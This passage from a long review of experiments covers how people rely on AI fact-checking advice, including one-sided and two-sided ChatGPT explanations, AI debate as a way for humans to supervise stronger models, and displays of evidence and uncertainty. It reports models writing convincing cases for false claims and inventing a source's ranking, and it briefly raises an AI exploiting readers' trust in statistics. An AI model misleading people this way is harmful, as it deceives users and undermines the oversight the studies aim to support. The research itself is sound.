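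Sixteen people saw the claims alone. Another 16 also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant. A third group saw a one-sided explanation by ChatGPT instead of the paragraphs. The researchers had given ChatGPT the claim and the ten paragraphs, and asked it to judge whether the claim was true on that evidence and explain its answer in a short paragraph. A fourth group saw both the Wikipedia paragraphs and the explanation.

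The last group read a *contrastive explanation*, which is a pair of AI-written explanations shown side by side, one arguing that the claim is true and the other that it is false. To produce them, the researchers gave ChatGPT the claim and the same Wikipedia paragraphs in two separate requests, asking it in one to explain why the claim was true and in the other why it was false. Participants saw no overall verdict. The researchers varied what they asked the model, but the participants typed no requests and only read different displays.

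People got 59% of the claims right on their own, 73% with the Wikipedia paragraphs and 74% with the one-sided explanation. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half minutes with the paragraphs. But ChatGPT's verdict was wrong on 22% of the claims. The table shows results for those claims separately from the rest, including for the groups that never saw the verdict.

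| What people saw with the claim | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Contrastive explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the one-sided explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people with no help. Reading both sides reduced this over-reliance, raising accuracy on these claims from 35% to 56% (p = 0.009). But it also increased under-reliance, lowering accuracy from 87% to 73% on claims where the one-sided explanation was right (p = 0.008). By the break-even formula, showing both sides would lead to more correct answers only if ChatGPT were right less than about 60% of the time. At its actual accuracy of 78%, people would get about 69% of the claims right after reading both sides,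 which is less than they got with the one-sided explanation.

People working alone judged 49% of the claims ChatGPT got wrong correctly, so the improvement from reading both sides mostly undid the harm that the wrong explanation would have done. Contrastive explanations did not help significantly more than the Wikipedia paragraphs on either kind of claim. Each figure in the last column comes from only about 70 judgements, because each group had 16 people and each person saw only four or five claims that ChatGPT had got wrong.

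### How asking for both sides creates false balance

One of the true claims was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why this was true, it correctly cited Voyager 2's flight past Neptune in 1989 and the 14 known moons. When they asked it to explain why the claim was false, it cited the same flight and moons, neither of which counts against the claim. It added that future missions had been proposed, and concluded that more than one spacecraft must have visited Neptune already. It also wrote that having 14 moons contradicts having more than 13.

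A careful reader can see that this second text fails, and such failures helped participants. In 27% of the reasons they gave for their judgements, participants said that both sides had ended up supporting the same answer. One false claim mentioned "the only verified original sled prop" from the film *Citizen Kane*. In its text supporting the claim, ChatGPT called it true but also wrote that there had been more than one sled. In several other cases, ChatGPT supported a claim that the researchers had asked it to refute.

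Some invented errors are much harder to spot. Another false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in history, with 2,326 wins. Both of ChatGPT's texts cited Wikipedia, the supporting one for third place and the refuting one for fifth. Fifth is correct, but a reader who doesn't follow baseball can't tell that from the two texts, and some participants believed the wrong one.

This is *false balance*, presenting two sides as equally strong when the evidence favours one. Here it results from how the researchers worded their prompts. When they asked whether a claim was true, ChatGPT could choose the answer that better fitted the Wikipedia paragraphs, but asking it to explain why the claim was false fixed the answer in advance, so its conclusion gave the reader no information about the claim.

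The weight of evidence, which Le and colleagues used for their bars, can put a number on this loss. Suppose that ChatGPT is right 78% of the time on true claims and equally often on false ones. The weight of its verdict "true" is then

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{verdict “true”} \mid \text{claim is true})}{P(\text{verdict “true”} \mid \text{claim is false})} = \ln \frac{0.78}{0.22} \approx 1.27.$$

A reader who starts with no idea whether the claim is true should think there is a 78% chance that it is after seeing this verdict. But ChatGPT will write a paragraph supporting the claim on request, whether or not the claim is true. Such a paragraph is about equally likely either way, so its existence has a weight of $\ln 1 = 0$. The reader can learn something only from how good the paragraph is compared with the one against the claim.

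Participants did try to compare the two sides, and in 42% of their reasons they said they had gone by which was more convincing. One person thought a supporting text was trying too hard to make the claim true. Comparing the sides worked fairly well on claims that ChatGPT had judged correctly, but barely better than chance on the others. This may be because the misleading or missing evidence that led ChatGPT to a wrong verdict also helped it write a good case for the wrong side.

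A user could ask for both sides and the strength of each in a single message. This would probably reduce the false balance, because the model could then rate the case against the accepted number of Neptune's moons as weak. But rating one side as far stronger is close to recommending it, and Si and colleagues did not test this kind of request.

### Debates with human judges

AI safety researchers have tested a similar procedure, called *debate*, as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two people or AI systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than the debaters picks one. Supporters hope that false statements are easier to refute than to defend, so that each debater will expose the other's false statements. In these experiments, the researchers decided which judges would read a debate. Some judges could question the debaters,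 but none chose whether to ask for a debate or an answer.

The first results were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about science-fiction stories. The 194 judges had only 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words. Some also saw short quotations the writers had picked for each side, and others saw both the quotations and the arguments. Judges were more accurate with the quotations, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

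Each writer had argued without answering the other side, so the researchers suspected that judges needed rebuttals. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added rebuttals, gave judges up to five minutes and let them abstain. Judges who saw only quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time. Those who also read the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers increased the penalty for mistakes, judges abstained more often and were wrong about 13% to 14% of the time, with or without the arguments and rebuttals.

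Debate worked better when judges could not read the story themselves. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to debate and judge similar questions. The debaters had read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate. They were right 74% of the time in other sessions, where a single adviser argued for a randomly assigned answer, either right or wrong (p = 0.04 for the difference).

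When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer had an advantage. Judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after talking to one adviser. One reason is that GPT-4 argued badly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a single GPT-4 adviser argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer misled the judge in 40% of cases.

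A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a clear benefit from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used the newer GPT-4-Turbo, had it draft each argument 16 times and kept the draft that a second model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing from a single AI adviser, and 60% with only the question and the two possible answers. Judges who only read a finished debate did as well as those who could ask questions during it, which is encouraging for people who would only read a two-sided text.

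These debates differ from ChatGPT's contrastive explanations mainly in what the judge can learn from them. Michael's and Khan's judges knew nothing about the stories, which were fiction, so every genuine quotation gave them information they could not have had otherwise. The judges in the experiments by Parrish and colleagues already had the quotations and some time with the story, and the arguments did not help them. The debates may therefore help largely because the debaters bring out evidence, and less because they argue.

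The quotations also have to be genuine. Khan and colleagues say that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence, because otherwise a debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is right. ChatGPT did much the same when it wrote that Wikipedia ranked Joe Torre third. The display did not mark that statement as false, and the participants who read it did not have the Wikipedia paragraphs. The experiments also differ in the skill of the debaters and the number of rounds, so the checked quotations may not fully explain the difference in results.

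Contrastive explanations also lack rebuttals, but rebuttals may matter less than expected. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares debates with two independent one-sided cases, using language models as judges. On easier questions, the judge was right 73.5% of the time after one case, 82.2% after two independent cases and 82.5% after a debate. On harder questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Seeing a case for each side accounted for nearly all of the gain from one case to a debate on easier questions, and more than half of it on harder ones. People might use rebuttals differently from language models, though the null result with human judges and written rebuttals is consistent with these findings.

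### Claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject people have strong opinions about. They asked 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. They also tested claims about climate change, but only with language models as judges.

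Participants first gave their own answer. They then had three rounds of discussion, either with two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides or with one copy that argued for a randomly chosen side. In both cases GPT-4o had relevant sources to cite. The debates raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy changed little with a single copy, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

Debate mainly helped people keep correct answers. Participants with mainstream beliefs switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates. For sceptics, debate was less than five points better than the single adviser, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debates, with a Brier score of 0.231 against 0.335 (lower is better). Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better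 than participants did with a single adviser.

False balance still misled some participants. Of those with mainstream beliefs who started with the right answer, about 13% abandoned it after a debate in which one copy of GPT-4o had argued for the wrong one. About 43% of those who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one, so the debates did more good than harm on average. They took around 11 minutes per claim, compared with one minute for participants who read ChatGPT's one-sided explanations.

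The comparison with a single adviser needs some care because that adviser was right only about half the time. Researchers chose this as a worst case for people who have to supervise an AI they can't trust, but most people would not consult an AI that was wrong so often. Rahman and colleagues report enough detail to work out how often people were right when the adviser was right and when it was wrong, and the results closely resemble those for ChatGPT's one-sided explanations.

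| | One side, which is right | One side, which is wrong | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | 87% | 35% | about 69% |
| Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o | 84% | 37% | 70% |

If people responded the same way to a more accurate adviser, one that was right more than about 70% of the time would lead to more correct answers than the debate. This estimate is rough, because people would probably follow the adviser more often if they knew it was usually right. Still, debate's advantage over an adviser that argues for a random side is little help in deciding whether to ask a fairly accurate AI for both sides or for its answer.

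### Sources within easy reach

Another way to guard against a wrong verdict is to show the verdict and make the sources easy to check. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, did this with 208 people and eight claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. Participants saw an AI's verdict, how certain the AI was, and two boxes they could click to open a source document. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third got no explanation. None of the displays argued for both sides.

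People followed the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. They followed wrong verdicts in 39.5% of cases with an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty and 35.5% with no explanation, but the type of explanation had no statistically reliable effect on how often people followed the AI's verdicts overall. Most people consulted the evidence. Nearly two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened one. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked when an AI gave links to outside sources.

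The 35.7% isn't directly comparable with the 65% of wrong verdicts that people followed after reading ChatGPT's one-sided explanations, because Warren's participants did not have to decide whether a claim was true. They could either use the AI's verdict or say that it needed more research, so rejecting a wrong verdict was easier than finding the right answer. All the groups could also open the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents reduced over-reliance.

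The results were less hopeful for participants in Si's experiment who saw a one-sided explanation next to the Wikipedia paragraphs. They spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, so they presumably read a good deal, but they judged only 43% of claims correctly when ChatGPT was wrong, which was not significantly better than with the explanation alone (p = 0.15). Ten paragraphs take more work to read than two documents, and for almost a fifth of the claims they did not contain all the evidence needed. A relevant source that is short enough to read may well help more, although explanations can also lead people to check less. In Warren's experiment, 83% of people without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups.

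Source documents can also create misplaced trust. Warren and colleagues removed the sources' names and told participants to consider the sources reasonably reliable. Some participants then looked for signs of quality in the text and took statistics as evidence that a source was respectable. An AI that writes arguments could presumably exploit this habit by including a few numbers.

### Does this apply to newer models?

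Si and colleagues used a version of ChatGPT from the summer of 2023, and models have improved a lot since, so the study's exact percentages are a poor guide to what people would do with a current model. People's readiness to follow a fluent one-sided text seems more likely to last, since it was almost as strong with GPT-4o, on different claims and after a much longer discussion.

Higher accuracy alone would make asking for both sides less attractive. If an AI were right on 95% of claims and people responded as they did to ChatGPT, they would get about 84% right with one-sided explanations and 72% with contrastive ones. Contrastive explanations could also help less on the claims the AI gets wrong. A better model is unlikely to write that 14 moons contradict "more than 13", so readers would lose one of the easiest ways to recognise the wrong side. Khan and colleagues found a possible sign of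 this when language models judged single advisers. Selecting for persuasiveness helped advisers arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones, and the judges became less accurate.

On the other hand, a better model might refuse to argue for a false claim, or label the case for it as weak. Either response would provide the information that ChatGPT's contrastive explanations lacked. A better model can also quote its sources more accurately, and software can check those quotations word for word, as it did in the debates about the science-fiction stories. Such a check would have caught an invented quotation about Joe Torre's ranking, but not the argument about Neptune, because its facts were correct but its conclusion was false.

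## Ten ways of showing an AI's work to human fact-checkers

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) added a word-for-word quotation check to an AI fact-checker, then tested which parts of its work people should see. Some people saw only the search results and quotations it had found, other groups saw its reasoning or its verdict, and one group saw two opposed cases. All the material came from the same AI, so the experiment gives a better idea than most of which parts of an AI's answer help people and which mislead them. It varied only the display, and participants typed no requests.

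The participants rated single sentences as accurate or inaccurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, had given in late 2023 and early 2024. In the paper's example, which comes from an answer about why some lakes are green, the sentence to check is that phosphorus and nitrogen fertilize algae. Three trained fact-checkers had rated every sentence, and the researchers treated the majority's rating as correct. They recruited the participants online without testing their fact-checking skill. They let all of them search the web, so even the group without AI help did some research.

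AI companies use ratings like these to train and evaluate their models. Jain and colleagues wanted to know what people can still contribute when an AI is better at rating than they are.

The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence for and against each one, and picked out short quotations. It then explained what the quotations implied and gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded the runs that failed an automatic format check, and took the majority verdict of the rest. The AI's confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority. If 20 of 33 valid runs ended in "accurate", the verdict was "accurate" with 61% confidence.

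The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual raters working without it were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among each sentence's raters was right 80.6% of the time.

### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

People can improve on an AI that is more accurate than they are if someone can tell in advance where it is likely to fail. The AI's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences. On these, its verdict was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority vote was right about 71% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore used the raters' vote on these 280 sentences and the AI's verdict on the other 1,638.

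The gain follows from simple counting. An AI that is right on 87.7% of all the sentences and 60.5% of the uncertain ones must be right on about 1,513 of the remaining 1,638. The raters add about 200 correct answers from the other 280:

$$\frac{1513 + 200}{1918} \approx 89.3\%.$$

This is better than either the AI or the raters alone. The result may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured it. The possible improvement was also limited, because even perfect raters could have corrected only the 110 or so mistakes the AI made on the uncertain sentences, not the 125 or so it made where it was more confident.

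On the uncertain sentences, the AI's verdicts are less accurate than people's, so it is far from clear that people should see its work. The researchers tested this with ten separate groups of about 72 raters. One group worked without AI help, and each of the others saw a different selection from the AI's output.

| What the raters saw | Accuracy on the uncertain sentences | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong, compared with unaided raters |
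|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 67.3% | |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear difference |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | No clear difference |
| Evidence and reasoning, with or without confidence | No clear gain | No clear difference |
| Verdict only | No clear gain | No clear difference |
| Verdict and confidence | No clear gain | Worse (p = 0.042) |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8%, no clear gain | Worse (p < 0.001) |
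| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | No clear gain | Worse (p < 0.001) |
| Two opposed cases | 64.9% | No clear difference |

Every group that saw the quoted evidence could also see the search results. Quoted evidence without reasoning or a verdict was the only form of help that made raters significantly more accurate than the unaided group (p = 0.023).

The paper gives the unaided score as 69.3% in a figure caption but 67.3% in the text. The lower number is almost certainly correct. Unaided raters were right on 71.3% of the sentences that the AI got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong, and weighting these rates by the share of sentences in each group gives $0.605 \times 71.3 + 0.395 \times 61.5 \approx 67.4$. The gain from quoted evidence was therefore six percentage points, not four.

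### What evidence did, and what the verdict added

Raters who saw quoted evidence did better than unaided raters when the AI's verdict was right and no worse when the verdict was wrong. Quoted evidence therefore avoided the usual trade-off between over-reliance and under-reliance.

| | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |

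The 2.5-point rise in the last column could easily be chance. Still, a form of help that raises accuracy by eight points when the AI is right and does no harm when it is wrong would be worth having however accurate the AI is. However, raters spent longer on each sentence with every form of AI output than with none, and longest with search results alone.

Jain and colleagues measure over-reliance differently from Le and colleagues. They ask whether raters do worse on the items the AI gets wrong than they would have done without it, so errors that raters would have made anyway do not count. By this measure, raters over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict together with its reasoning, its confidence or both.

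Wrong AI verdicts did the most damage when raters also saw the AI's reasoning. For cases where the AI was wrong, Jain and colleagues report a regression coefficient of −0.768 for the display with evidence, reasoning and verdict, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 0.46. That changes odds of 61.5 to 38.5 into about 43 to 57, so these raters were right on roughly 43% of the sentences the AI got wrong. For their overall accuracy to reach 69.8%, they must have been right on about 87% of the others. Si's participants had almost the same two accuracy rates when they read ChatGPT's explanation next to the Wikipedia paragraphs. In both experiments, people often followed a wrong verdict that came with reasons, even though they had sources in front of them.

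Only the two displays that combined reasoning with a verdict differed clearly from the rest. A verdict with a confidence score produced significant over-reliance and a verdict alone did not, but the results don't support calling one dangerous and the other safe. The coefficient for a verdict with confidence was −0.356, and the displays without significant over-reliance had coefficients as large as −0.343.

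Raters over-relied on the AI even though the instructions told them that it was still learning and that they should be critical of it, and the display labelled its verdict as a prediction that could be incorrect. Over-reliance also persisted in a further test that doubled raters' hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their sentences right. The bonus seems to have made people try harder, since unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters with the same bonus (p < 0.001), so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation for over-reliance.

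Compared with showing the AI's reasoning and verdict, showing evidence alone lowered raters' errors by about 21 points where the AI was wrong and raised them by about 8 points where it was right. By the break-even formula, evidence alone works better when the AI is right less than about 73% of the time, and the fuller answer works better above that. The AI was right on 60.5% of the uncertain sentences, but its accuracy over all 1,918 sentences was above the threshold. Jain and colleagues did find that some fuller displays beat evidence alone where the AI was more confident. On those sentences, however, the AI's own verdicts were more accurate than the raters were with any display, so there was little reason to consult the raters.

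The benefit of showing quoted evidence without reasoning or a verdict is less well established than the harm of showing reasoning with a verdict. The researchers compared nine forms of help with the unaided group. Even if none of them made any difference, the chance of at least one comparison reaching p = 0.023 would be up to about one in five. Evidence was also not significantly better than most of the other displays, including search results alone. In the test with bonuses, raters with evidence scored 72.4% and unaided raters 68.9%, a gap in the same direction that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35).

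### The two opposed cases

One group saw two complete outputs for each sentence, one concluding that it was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Each output contained search results, quotations, reasoning and a verdict. These raters scored 64.9%, the lowest of the ten groups. Their score was not significantly below that of the unaided raters, but it was clearly below that of the raters who saw evidence alone (p = 0.003). The
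 latter difference is too large to attribute to making many comparisons.

The researchers chose the two cases from the AI's 50 runs, using a second model trained on human preferences to pick the best output for each verdict. Si and colleagues had instead told ChatGPT which side to defend. On the uncertain sentences, at least 38% of the valid runs went against the majority, so the AI reached both conclusions fairly often without being told to. This method should have produced fewer absurd arguments than asking ChatGPT to explain why a true claim about Neptune was false. But it did not show raters which case was stronger, and on these sentences the split between the AI's runs gave little indication of that either.

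Raters who saw the opposed cases did about as well as unaided raters, whether the AI's majority verdict was right or wrong. That is roughly what would happen if many of them ignored the AI's output and did their own research. Jain and colleagues suspect this happened because the two cases together were twice as long as the next longest display. They also note that they hadn't trained the AI to argue for both sides and that the method could be much improved. The result is therefore weak evidence against debate in general.

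These raters also saw quotations from both sides. Any benefit the quotations gave the evidence group disappeared when they were placed inside two long arguments with contradictory verdicts. The experiment can't separate the effect of the length from the effect of the contradiction. Showing another group only quotations for and against the sentence would have helped separate them, but no group saw such a display.

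The raters could look things up for themselves, unlike the judges in the more successful debates. The opposing cases therefore added less for the raters than the debaters' quotations did for those judges. The quoted evidence also had less to add for the raters, but it still seems to have helped them.

### Raters with more practice

The paper's main result is that the AI and people shown quoted evidence were together right on 91.3% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Together they made about 70 fewer mistakes. Jain and colleagues also compare this result with the 89.3% from combining the AI with unaided raters, so the evidence appears to add two percentage points.

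That comparison is less fair than it looks, because the 89.3% came from the first wave of the experiment and the 91.3% from a later run open to all previous participants. If people rated the same 280 uncertain sentences in the later run, their majority vote must have been right on about 85% of them, whereas individual raters with evidence had been right on 73.3%. Voting and practice probably explain much of that difference, as Jain and colleagues partly acknowledge.

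A final wave compared aided and unaided raters from the same more experienced pool, at the same time and on all 1,918 sentences. Unaided raters did much better than in the first wave, with individual accuracy on the full set rising from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the uncertain sentences they reached 74.1%, slightly higher than the earlier raters had with evidence. Showing raters evidence no longer made a significant difference. When the researchers combined the raters' votes with the AI's verdicts, accuracy was 90.3% without evidence and 90.5% with it. Nearly all of the gain over the AI alone therefore came from sending the right sentences to people, rather than from showing them evidence.

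Raters who saw the AI's full output (reasoning, verdict and confidence) now did worse than unaided raters, getting 70.0% of the uncertain sentences right compared with 74.1% (p = 0.004). In the earlier wave, the benefit of this display when the AI was right had roughly equalled its harm when the AI was wrong. Better raters have less to gain from the AI's correct verdicts because they would have got more of those sentences right anyway, but a persuasive wrong verdict can still mislead them.

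Practice may explain the improvement, but the researchers did not assign anyone to practise. Some raters had done other fact-checking tasks in the meantime, and people who chose to come back may have been better from the start. Participants could also take part under more than one condition. Whatever the cause, the results suggest that a display suited to beginners may be useless or harmful for people who already know how to check a claim. Most experiments on AI advice test each person in a single session, so they would not detect this.

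### Two likely answers from GPT-5-mini

Rishub Jain later directed *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a broader study with a newer model. The researchers collected 1,886 questions on long stories, advanced science, logic puzzles and obscure facts. Some were about whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and rated its own confidence.

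On the questions where the model was least confident, 46 people saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. This display falls between a recommendation and arguments for every option, because it narrows the choice to two and gives reasons for both but doesn't name one as correct. The researchers had prompted the model for two answers, and the participants didn't write any prompts themselves. Both these participants and the unaided group could search the web and consult other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them entirely.

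| | Unaided | With the model's two likeliest answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 122 test questions | 28.4% | 38.3% |
| Model's own answer right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Model's own answer wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The two answers raised people's accuracy by almost ten percentage points, but only to about the model's own level of 37.7% on these questions. Most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly. The 5.3-point gain on the others was not statistically significant. Pooling people's answers made the benefit much smaller. A majority vote was right on 35.2% of the questions without help and 38.5% with it.

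Xu and colleagues describe the pattern as over-reliance. When the model's answer was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time and were then right only 22% of the time, presumably when the second suggestion was correct. When people rejected the suggestions, they were right 28.9% of the time. But by the measure in the DeepMind experiment there was no over-reliance, because people did no worse on the model's mistakes than they did unaided. It would be more accurate to say that two answers with explanations gave people little help in catching the model's errors. The contrast between the two kinds of question is also somewhat uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals for the gains overlap (6 to 29 points and −2 to 13 points).

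The researchers read through the questions to see where the suggestions had worked. Suggestions helped most when they made an answer easier to check. A reader with a specific answer in mind knows which passage to look for in a full-length story, and accuracy on the story questions rose from 35.4% to 54.2%. Suggestions that were nearly right could also help, because people could correct the remaining error. Suggestions did harm on tedious problems, such as long chains of nested true-or-false conditions. People could solve these alone if they worked carefully, but a suggested answer gave them a way to skip the work.

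People also showed signs of anchoring on the first suggestion. On several science and logic questions that they got wrong even though one of the two suggestions was right, the correct one came second. This impression comes from a handful of questions, and the researchers did not vary the order to test it.

The method of sending uncertain questions to people did not transfer well. In its best form it raised accuracy on the main test questions from 68.9% to 69.3%, too small a gain for the study to detect reliably. On only 8.9% of the questions was the model wrong and people's majority vote right, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached about 78%. The model's confidence was also a poor indicator of which questions those were, and on the transcripts of possibly deceptive assistants it was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong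 ones.

### Quotations and arguments

A language model can write an argument for almost any claim, but when it quotes a web page, it is limited to what somebody has already published. Both arguments and quotations can still support a wrong conclusion.

As a made-up example, suppose that 60% of the web pages about a true claim support it, while only 5% of the pages about a false claim do. A page chosen at random is then 12 times as likely to support a true claim as a false one, so a supporting quotation from it has a weight of evidence of $\ln 12 \approx 2.5$. The paragraphs that ChatGPT wrote on request had a weight of zero because they were equally likely whether the claim was true or false.

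But an AI doesn't choose pages at random. Suppose that it looks through 20 pages and shows the reader any supporting quotation it finds. It will almost certainly find one if the claim is true. If the claim is false, the chance of finding at least one is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, assuming that the pages make their errors independently. The weight of the quotation is now only

$$\ln \frac{1}{0.64} \approx 0.45.$$

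A reader who began with no idea whether the claim was true should be 92% confident in it after seeing the randomly chosen quotation, but only 61% confident after seeing the selected one. Searching hard for support can therefore remove most of a quotation's value as evidence. An AI asked to find quotations for one side is doing this kind of search.

The quotations in the DeepMind experiment were not a neutral selection either, because they were chosen by a run of the AI that had reached the majority verdict, even when that verdict was wrong. This may have done less damage because the AI had looked for information on both sides of each claim, and the raters could open the full search results to see what it had left out.

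The raters could also understand the quotations without knowing the AI's conclusion, whereas the bars in the house-price experiment were hard to understand when the prediction was hidden. For example, a health agency's sentence about how much vitamin C adults need makes sense by itself.

In a sample output from Jain and colleagues' paper, the AI checks whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. It reasons that adults need 40 milligrams a day and that 100 grams of strawberries contain 58.8 milligrams, and concludes with 95% confidence that the sentence is accurate. But one of the sources it quotes describes the vitamin C content of strawberries as highly variable, generally between 5 and 50 milligrams per 100 grams. At the bottom of that range, 100 grams would supply only an eighth of the daily requirement. The verdict is probably still right, since most strawberries will contain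 more than that, but a person who read only the reasoning and not the quotations would not learn that the figures disagree.

Quotations may mislead less partly because readers have to work out what follows from them, whereas readers who see a verdict with reasons can accept both at once. The results for raters who saw evidence and reasoning without a verdict make it harder to tell whether the verdict or the reasons cause over-reliance. These raters did not clearly over-rely on the AI, but they did not clearly benefit from it either.

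A word-for-word match guarantees only that the quoted words are on the page. The display included a warning to raters that a genuine quotation could still be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant. People who ask an ordinary chatbot for sources may have no guarantee that the quoted words are on the cited pages unless they open those pages themselves.

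## Asking for uncertainty, or for reasoning with the answer withheld

The borrower choosing a mortgage could also ask the AI which parts of its answer it is unsure about, or ask it to explain how to think about the choice without telling her what to choose. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested displays that resemble answers to these requests. They changed only what participants saw, and no participant typed a request or asked the model a follow-up question.

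The researchers recruited 400 people online and gave each of them four tasks. Two were difficult LSAT logic questions with five options each. In the other two, participants estimated how many items were in a photographed glass jar. One jar held 403 chickpeas and the other held 856 jellybeans. Participants answered each question alone, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had prepared good and bad advice beforehand and picked between them at random, so about half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong. They asked participants not to look anything up.

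One group read ordinary advice, which gave an answer and an explanation. Each of the other three groups read an altered version:

- *Disclaimer.* The same advice, followed by a fixed sentence asking the reader to verify it because the AI might not know the full context.
- *Highlighting.* The same advice, with doubtful words in colour. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and gives each one a probability. Tokens below about 37% appeared in red and those between 37% and 61% in pink. A key explained that red meant uncertain and pink slightly uncertain, but not how the researchers had measured this.
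- *Answer withheld.* Reasoning that supported an answer without stating it. For the logic questions, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to argue by paraphrase and never name the option. For the jars, they deleted the last step of the calculation.

Advice with the answer withheld gives reasons for one hidden answer, so it isn't a list of pros and cons. How well it hides the answer depends on the task. One logic question asked why cyclists who always wear helmets have fewer collisions, although making helmets compulsory does not reduce collisions overall. The correct option was that only very careful riders wear helmets when the law doesn't require it. The advice explained that cautious riders are the ones likely to wear helmets voluntarily, so the reader only had to find the option that meant the same thing. When the task was to estimate how many chickpeas were in a jar, the reader still had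 to divide the volume of the jar by the volume of a chickpea.

### Less over-reliance, but little better judgement

Bo and colleagues measured reliance only where a person's first answer differed from the advice. They counted over-reliance when someone switched to advice that was no better than their own answer, and under-reliance when someone rejected advice that would have improved their answer. In the table, a person counts as following the advice on the jars if their answer moved more than halfway towards it.

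| Advice | Logic: over-reliance | Logic: under-reliance | Jars: over-reliance | Jars: under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56% | 34% | 61% | 20% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 53% | 26% |
| Highlighting | 38% | 48% | 58% | 20% |
| Answer withheld | 37% | 42% | 45% | 55% |

On the logic questions, highlighting and withholding the answer both significantly reduced over-reliance (p = 0.01 and p = 0.002). Under-reliance rose by 14 and 8 points, although either rise could be due to chance. To see whether people had become better at telling good advice from bad, the researchers divided the rate at which people followed helpful advice by the rate at which they followed unhelpful advice, so a ratio of 1 means people followed both equally often. The ratio was 1.17 with ordinary advice, 1.35 with highlighting and 1.54 with the answer withheld, but neither increase was statistically significant.

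Only the disclaimer significantly improved this ratio, to 1.62 (p = 0.04). This is surprising because its wording was the same whether the advice was good or bad. It may have prompted people to reread the question, which can help them check a logic answer. The improvement may also be due to chance, because the researchers made nine such comparisons on the logic questions alone without correcting for multiple comparisons, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio on the jars. The researchers warn that people may learn to ignore a message they see every time.

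None of the three changes made the final answers significantly more accurate. Across all groups, people got 36.0% of the logic questions right on their own and 46.1% after reading the advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always known whether to switch. Reducing over-reliance did not always produce more correct answers, because keeping one's own wrong answer instead of adopting the AI's wrong answer counted as an improvement.

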